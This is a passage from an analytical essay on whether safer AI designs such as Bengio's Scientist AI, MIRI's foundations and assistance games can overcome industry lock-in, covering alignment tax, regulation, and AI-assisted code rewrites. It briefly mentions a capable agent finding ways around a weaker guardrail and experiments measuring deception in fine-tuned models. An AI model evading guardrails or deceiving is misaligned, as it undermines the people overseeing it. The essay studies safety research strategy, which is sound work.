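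The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs meant to trick the system, or agents built on top of the predictor. Even a predictor that drew the best possible conclusions from its data could overlook a danger that barely appears in the data. There is not yet a finished algorithm for converting raw text into claims and facts, only a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

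Bengio prefers this approach to mathematical proofs of safety like those in the original Safeguarded AI plan, because nobody can write a formula for "harm" that covers human society. Scientist AI would use the ordinary word "harm" instead. If it were unclear whether something counted as harm, the estimated probability of harm would be further from zero, and the guardrail would probably reject the request. This approach gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, and the system might reject many harmless requests.

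### What would developers have to change?

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that for Scientist AI, only the training objective and the handling of data need to change. Developers could use transformers or whatever architecture works best, and would benefit from other companies' improvements to it. Scientist AI is therefore an alternative training recipe, and a developer who adopted it could keep its chips and nearly all of its software.

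The change is still substantial, because the mathematical guarantee holds only for models trained from scratch, not for existing models that are fine-tuned. Developers would also have to give up reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and in agents. Bengio would instead train the system on records of what agents did and what happened next. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

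Wiblin was sceptical because companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics, which was then unpublished. He added that, because of competition, even companies with enough money have little attention to spare for a different approach. This fits Gan's model, in which lost time deters labs more than anything else.

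Using Scientist AI as a guardrail for existing agents would avoid the problem, because companies would add it to their products without replacing anything. Wiblin estimated that the guardrail would roughly double computing costs if it had to be as capable as the agent, and Bengio agreed. A smaller one would be cheaper, but a clever agent might find ways around it.

Nobody has yet shown that any of this works in practice. LawZero's list of research includes an experiment in which ordinary language models detected interference with their own activations, but it includes no results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio has described two tests. In the first, LawZero would train a model with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception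 falls as fine-tuning continues.

Preliminary work has revealed a problem with the second test. Most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers trained them too closely to the benchmarks. Whatever the cause, this drop will make it hard to tell how much of any loss in capability comes from the new objective.

At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. This is enough for a proof of concept, but Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions.

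### Will it come too late?

Wiblin also told Bengio that an AI company might object that the idea is nice in theory but there is no time for it. He gave a numerical version of the objection too. If the risk of disaster is 50% and simple fixes to present systems could reduce it to 10%, the fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect design could then remove only the last 10.

One of Bengio's replies is that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. But the same stakes apply to monitoring, interpretability and every other kind of safety research, so they aren't a reason to choose one kind over another.

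His argument for diversification is better. He says Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies spend, and that people can pursue it alongside the fixes. Wiblin's figures compare two whole programmes, but a funder has to decide where to spend the next million dollars. If thousands of people already work on the fixes, and the fixes can't get the risk below 10%, the next million may well reduce the risk more if it goes to the neglected design.

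Bengio's strongest reply is that the plan should produce something useful whenever time runs out. A rough guardrail would come first, though it probably wouldn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. A version that can act as an agent would follow, which Bengio admits "might take more years than months". LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. If decisive systems arrive in five years on average, as in the earlier example, a guardrail that is one year away has an 82% chance of arriving before them, and an agent that is five years away has a 37% chance. If decisive systems arrive in two years on average, the chances fall to 61% and 8%.

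The objection is therefore serious for the agent and much less so for the guardrail. But if used only as a guardrail, Scientist AI would be a way of making other companies' AI safe, in Russell's terms, and would offer only part of the gain. Lock-in has little to do with the objection, since developers change their training recipes often enough that o should be fairly high.

### MIRI gives up on a technical solution

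MIRI attempted the most radical change of the five. Besides its theoretical work, it began a project in 2017 to find new foundations for machine learning that would replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. It wanted AI that people could understand and direct from the start. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders can't judge how close it came. At the end of 2020 it announced that progress had been much slower than hoped and that it was looking for other plans.

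In January 2024 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It did so mainly because it thought that safety research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action more achievable. Several of its theorists left that year to continue their work elsewhere. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

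MIRI's search for new foundations failed because it never produced a replacement for deep learning. Such a replacement would have faced the highest switching costs of any of these designs. MIRI later changed its strategy because it doubted that the research could succeed in time.

### Did lock-in stop any of them?

| Design and date | Level it would change | State in late 2026 | Weakest term so far |
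|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games, 2016 | Training recipe | Developers learn rewards from people but mostly ignore the uncertainty | Success, because the theory was slow to scale up |
| MIRI's new foundations, 2017 | Learning method | Abandoned | Success |
| AI services, 2019 | Form of the product | Companies sell general agents | Adoption, because customers prefer agents |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | Form of the product | Builds proof tools for AI agents to use | Success, because others would do the work, and adoption by governments |
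| Scientist AI, 2025 | Training recipe | Well funded, with a theory but no trained system | Success, which nobody has tested |

None of these programmes produced a finished, competitive design that developers then turned down because switching cost too much. The argument for the research usually failed first for a more ordinary reason: the research was difficult, somebody else was going to do it, or customers wanted something different.

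Three of the five programmes date from before ChatGPT, when the lock-in argument implies their chances were best. None of the three was adopted, although being early gave assistance games time to influence how developers think about rewards. Five cases are far too few to compare the success rates of early and late programmes, and the two late ones have not had time to succeed or fail.

Lock-in might still have done harm earlier. If nearly all the money and talent go to the dominant design, as Acemoglu's model predicts, the alternatives will look unpromising because hardly anyone has worked on them. A low s would then be partly a result of convergence. MIRI never had more than a few dozen staff, while thousands of people were improving deep learning, so we can't tell from its failure whether a replacement was impossible or MIRI just lacked the money and people to develop one.

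LawZero is a better test because it has C$300 million. If its small models turn out to be less honest than promised, or much less capable than ordinary ones, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation. If they do well and companies still ignore them, it will be the first clear case in AI of the problem the lock-in argument describes.

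## What could make developers switch after they have converged?

Even if LawZero's small models turn out well, companies will still need a reason to adopt the design. They might switch if the change is cheap, their usual methods have stopped improving, laws require or encourage it, an accident or an agreement gives them time to rebuild, or AI can do most of the rebuilding.

### Designs that need little rebuilding

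A retrofit reuses most of a developer's models, hardware and software. Scientist AI would be a retrofit if companies used it only as a guardrail. This reuse keeps the switching cost low, so the main obstacle is the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as how much a model's score on general tests falls after safety training.

Measurements of the tax vary widely. In *Safety Tax* (2025), safety training cut the average accuracy of reasoning models by 7.09% with one set of training examples and by 30.91% with another, called DirectRefusal, which also improved safety more. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training a model with 7 billion weights on DirectRefusal cut its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the researchers adjusted the examples to suit the model better, accuracy fell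 only to 48.7%, and the model was about as safe or safer. More than three quarters of the original loss therefore came from the choice of examples.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report no loss of general reasoning at all, on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and calculate how each kind would change the weights. If the safety change *s* conflicts with the reasoning change *r*, they remove the conflicting part:

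corrected safety change = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

Suppose safety training would raise one weight by 3 and lower another by 2, while reasoning practice would raise the second weight by 1. The corrected safety change still raises the first weight by 3 but leaves the second alone. This avoids harming reasoning, at least when the steps are small, but makes the safety change 17% smaller. To limit this reduction, Sun and colleagues pick reasoning problems that conflict with safety as little as possible.

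In these studies, safety mostly means not helping with harmful requests, so a low tax is little evidence that the tax would also be low for making a model honest or easy to understand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

Deeper changes can be far more expensive. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's readable transformers, which perform simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. In the sparsest versions, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. But Gao and colleagues think these networks are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". OpenAI has begun to build links that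 translate between a sparse network and an ordinary one at each layer. With this form of retrofit, a developer could keep selling the ordinary model.

A retrofit's drawback is that it usually changes less than a complete replacement. In a hypothetical example, a retrofit with a 50% chance of adoption and a gain of 15 if adopted has an expected gain of 7.5, while a complete replacement with a 5% chance and a gain of 100 has an expected gain of 5. If the replacement's chance were 10%, its expected gain would be 10, and it would be the better project.

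### A stall in scaling

Scott Alexander expects that companies would try existing proposals for other designs if making language models larger stopped improving them. A stall would also give a safer design more time. In the earlier example, the value of a finished result rises from 2.6 to 4.5 if decisive systems arrive in 20 years on average instead of 5.

However, companies whose progress had stalled would be looking for more capable designs. Developers adopted linear attention because it saved memory and computation, and MiniMax dropped it when it did badly at reasoning. Suppose a company tests five proposals, one of which is safer than the rest, and adopts the most capable. If all five are equally likely to be the most capable, the safer one has a 20% chance of being adopted. If an alignment tax makes it half as likely as each of the others to be the most capable, its chance falls to 11%.

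A safer design would do better if a safety problem were holding the company back. For example, customers might refuse to let agents handle their money because the agents were unpredictable. A more reliable design would then also be more profitable.

Progress shows little sign of stalling so far, at least on AI research tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on a set of machine learning problems. The quality of the best models' results, relative to human experts' results, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

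### Laws and lawsuits

A law could require a safer design, or make developers pay for more of the harm they cause to others. The main AI laws in force in 2026 do not require a particular architecture or training recipe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents. The AI Act's rule that people must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems comes closest to a design requirement, but it does not apply yet, and a conventional model with suitable controls could satisfy it.

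These laws favour some designs by accident, because they use training computation to help decide which models face the strictest duties. The thresholds are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. The brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects might need only one gaming graphics card and would fall far below both, although the EU can also designate models below its threshold for these duties.

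Liability could give developers a stronger reason to switch. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Someone harmed by an AI agent could point to a safer design and argue that the developer should have used it. Research on a design nobody had adopted could then change what developers do, but only if it produced something practical enough to convince a court.

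Courts have barely begun to apply this law to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the parties later agreed to settle. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Keep The Future Human proposes going further, with the strictest liability for AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. This would directly favour the "Tool" systems it advocates.

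Regulation can also entrench the usual design. American nuclear regulators wrote most of their rules for light-water reactors, which made other reactors harder to license. AI regulators could make the same mistake if their tests assume that every system is a language model. A law that requires an alternative before the alternative works may later be relaxed, as California's 1990 rule on electric cars was.

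### An accident or an agreed pause

A serious accident might make developers consider dangers they had ignored. Indonesia's planthopper crisis helped end the country's dependence on insecticides. But companies and regulators often respond to a disaster by repairing the existing design. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing kept the design and revised the flight-control software that had contributed to the crashes. After the Fukushima accident, American regulators ordered reactor owners to add portable emergency equipment and, at some plants, stronger vents, while Germany decided to close its reactors. Neither country switched to pebble-bed reactors, which were not commercially available.

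An agreed pause would remove a different obstacle, the fear of falling behind. The lab in the earlier example faced a switching cost of 40 and counted a net benefit of only 25. If 20 of the 40 came from losing ground to competitors, a pause by all developers would reduce the cost to 20, and the lab would switch.

The length of the pause would limit what the lab could switch to. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, so a year might be long enough to adopt a training recipe that researchers had already tested, but it would be too short to develop a new chip, which takes two to three years, or to finish a five-year research project started at the same time. Such an agreement may also never happen. Ammann has become less hopeful about timely international agreement, and the labs in Gan's model refuse to slow down alone.

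### AI that does the rebuilding

The best evidence that AI can make switching easier comes from software. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, began in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The team kept finding memory errors that another language, Rust, would have prevented. But Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done it. Until recently, the choice of language for a project like Bun was "a one-way decision".

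In May 2026 Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Some copies wrote the code, while others saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. After 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests, and Sumner merged it. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. The new version introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed, and it fixed 128 older ones.

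If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, AI cut the cost of the rewrite by a factor of less than four and the time by a factor of about 33. The time saved may matter more to AI companies, since lost time deters the labs most in Gan's model.

GitHub made a similar change to the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. It took three weeks of Toub's time and cost around $120,000 in AI use. Toub thinks the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced one component at a time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted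 Rewrite* (2026), it made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

### Retraining a model is harder than rewriting a program

Engineer's Codex points out that rewriting suits AI agents because the old program acts as a specification for the new one. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. A developer that adopts a safer training recipe has no such specification, because it wants the new model to behave differently from the old one, and nobody has a complete test for safe behaviour. Mistakes are also harder to repair in a trained model, because a fault may involve billions of weights and require more training, whereas Bun's engineers could correct a few lines of code.

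Having AI write the code also wouldn't remove the computing costs. Suppose that writing code makes up 20% of the cost of moving to a new design, experiments 50% and the final training run 30%. Even if AI made the code free, 80% of the cost would remain.

Choosing better experiments would save more. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this on eight research problems, where the model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If the same efficiency applied to the experiments in the example, their cost would fall from 50% to 22% of the original switching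 cost, and the total would fall to 52%.

This evidence might not apply to research on safer designs, because every problem came with a quick and reliable score, and researchers usually have no reliable score for safety. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

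The test also didn't ask models to choose which problem to work on. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the human solutions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. AI can probably already help a company adapt a design that someone else has worked out, but the test is weak evidence that AI could invent one.

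### Could AI make lock-in worse?

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that AI could become the most powerful cause of lock-in ever created. If scientists use AI mainly to get faster results from their present theories, they will have more to lose by abandoning those theories. The paper is about science in general and has no data on AI companies, but its argument could plausibly apply to them.

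Suppose the usual design is 10 units ahead and improves by 1 a year, while a younger rival improves by 3 a year. The rival catches up in five years. If AI makes both improve five times as fast, the rival catches up in one year. But suppose companies use AI mostly on the usual design, so that it improves ten times as fast and the rival only three times as fast. The usual design then gains 10 a year and the rival 9, so the rival never catches up. Even an equal speed-up may not help, since decisive systems could also arrive five times sooner.

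The outcome therefore depends largely on who controls the AI and what they ask it to do. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) predicts that control over the means of producing software will become strategically more important as AI does more of the work. It would be awkward for researchers to rely on a company's AI to develop an alternative to that company's design.

AI might also follow the field's fashions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were much worse at matching concrete approaches. This test doesn't measure whether AI would recognise a good unfashionable idea, because it scores proposals by how closely they resemble what the field did next.

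Mabrok also gives reasons why AI might help people escape lock-in. AI has no career invested in the dominant approach, and its training data includes abandoned approaches. For example, the mathematician William Clifford published a unified algebra for geometry in 1878, but most physicists neglected it until David Hestenes began reviving it in the 1960s. AI could search for other forgotten ideas that solve current problems, if somebody wrote them down.

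### Choosing research that can wait for a window

A safety researcher can't know which of these opportunities will come first, but a design that needs little rebuilding has an advantage in all of them. A company whose progress has stalled will want something it can test quickly, and a pause may be short. But researchers who work only on such designs give up the deepest changes, such as replacing deep learning, which might bring the largest gains.

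A company will also want to know that the design works at scale. Small tests can make a design look better or worse than it is, and they made transformers look worse at vision than they turned out to be. But large tests are expensive, so a researcher who runs one can explore fewer ideas.

Suppose that a small test costs 1 unit and a large one costs 10, that 5% of ideas are good, and that a good idea has a 30% chance of adoption after a large test but only 3% without one. If a funder with 20 units gave 20 ideas small tests, or gave two ideas large tests without screening them first, the chance that developers adopt one of the ideas would be about 3% either way. Screening ten ideas with small tests and giving the best one a large test would raise the chance to 12%, if the small tests reliably identify a good idea. Most researchers should therefore probably start with small tests, but somebody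 has to be willing to pay for the large test before an opportunity to switch arises.

Good documentation would let other people finish the work, perhaps with AI. Besides a paper, they would need the code, the data, a record of what failed and, if possible, tests that work on any architecture. Bun's tests worked regardless of the language Bun was written in, so they could check the Rust version. Similar tests for Scientist AI might check whether a system can distinguish what people claim from what is true. Preparing this material takes time away from new results, and academics get little credit for it. Publishing can also help companies build more capable systems without adopting the safer parts.

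Finally, a project is less risky if part of it improves today's systems. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a method that complements developers' existing safety training, so they could benefit from it without giving anything up. However, such additions could make the dominant design more acceptable and weaken the case for leaving it. Companies might also have developed them anyway, as ARIA expected with much of the work it cancelled. If a company would pay for a component today, researchers who want to work on alternatives should probably leave it to the company.
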